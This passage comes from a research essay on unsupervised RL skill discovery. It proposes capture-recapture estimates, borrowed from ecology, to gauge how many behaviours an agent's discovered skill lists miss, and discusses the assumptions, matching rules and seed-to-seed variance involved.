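The method has to examine the agent that contains the planted behaviours. DIAYN and METRA start from new weights, so they would have to learn those behaviours again to find them. For these methods, the first team could instead plant opportunities in the environment, such as a hidden switch that opens a gate or a simulator flaw that lets an agent climb a wall. Counting how many of these the skills exploit would measure recall for what the environment permits, but not for what any particular trained agent can do.

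### A proposal: compare independent runs

Given two lists of an agent's skills, capture-recapture could estimate how many behaviours are missing from both lists. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose one discovery run finds 40 skills, an independent run finds 30, and 20 of these match. The run with 30 skills has found half of the other run's 40. If it finds half of everything, its 30 skills are half of the total, which must be about 60:

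N = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the runs found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different skills out of an estimated 60, so the combined list is missing about ten and has a recall of about 83 per cent. The estimate of 60 is rough because the numbers are small, and its standard margin of error runs from about 50 to 70.

The formula assumes that finding a skill in one run makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Two runs of the same method will usually violate this assumption because some behaviours are easier to find than others. For example, an agent might have 50 easy behaviours and 50 hard ones, with each run having an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy one and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, a run finds 40 easy behaviours and five hard ones, and the two runs have 32.5 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of 45 × 45 / 32.5 ≈ 62, which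 misses more than a third of the agent's 100 behaviours.

Behaviours that the method can never find don't affect the estimate. If the objective makes training drop a skill, as in the world with three actions, every run will drop it, and close agreement between the runs will make the list look complete.

Comparing lists from different methods would help reveal missing skills. On the half cheetah, DIAYN finds flips and DADS avoids them, so comparing their lists would show a gap that comparing two DADS runs would not. Both lists would still omit anything that the sensors don't register.

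Someone also has to decide when two skills match. A fish either has a mark or it doesn't, but two ways of walking can be more or less alike. The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is:

| Matches between lists of 40 and 30 skills | Estimated total | Recall of the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 10, under a strict rule | 120 | 50% |
| 20 | 60 | 83% |
| 30, under a loose rule | 40 | 100% |

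Skills can't be matched across runs by code number, since code 7 may refer to a different skill in each run. A reviewer could compare state occupancies, but would have to choose a distance measure and a threshold, which again means deciding which differences matter. The reviewer would also have to remove duplicates within each list before matching, or one skill may match several.

Some skills don't have natural boundaries. On a square grid, one ideal DIAYN run with two skills may divide the floor into top and bottom halves, and another may divide it into left and right. Each skill from one run then overlaps equally with both skills from the other. Under a strict matching rule, no skills match, so the capture-recapture estimate of the total is infinite, even though both runs covered the entire grid. Capture-recapture therefore suits lists of separate events, such as opening a gate or knocking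 over a glass, better than lists of regions.

### How much do runs differ?

Comparing skill sets would be most informative if researchers knew how much the sets usually vary between random seeds. DIAYN's imitation test directly compares seeds, because each recording comes from one seed and the skill that imitates it comes from another. However, its results cover only two simple control problems, and they give the distance to the nearest skill rather than the number of skills that two runs share.

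The GenDa paper provides indirect evidence on bodies that are harder to control. It freezes the skills, trains a controller to choose among them, and measures how often the agent reaches its goal. On the simplest humanoid task, CSF averaged a success rate of 0.35 with a spread of 0.34 over four seeds, and METRA averaged 0.52 with a spread of 0.12. In an easy maze, CSF averaged 0.34 with a spread of 0.40. A spread as large as the average means that some runs did far better than others. Some of this variation may come from training the controller, so it doesn't show how much the skill sets differed. Two runs with the same success rate could also have learned different skills.

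Benchmark studies such as Xiao and colleagues' already train ten seeds per method. Saving the skill set from each seed and comparing every pair would give 45 comparisons for each method and body, with no additional training.
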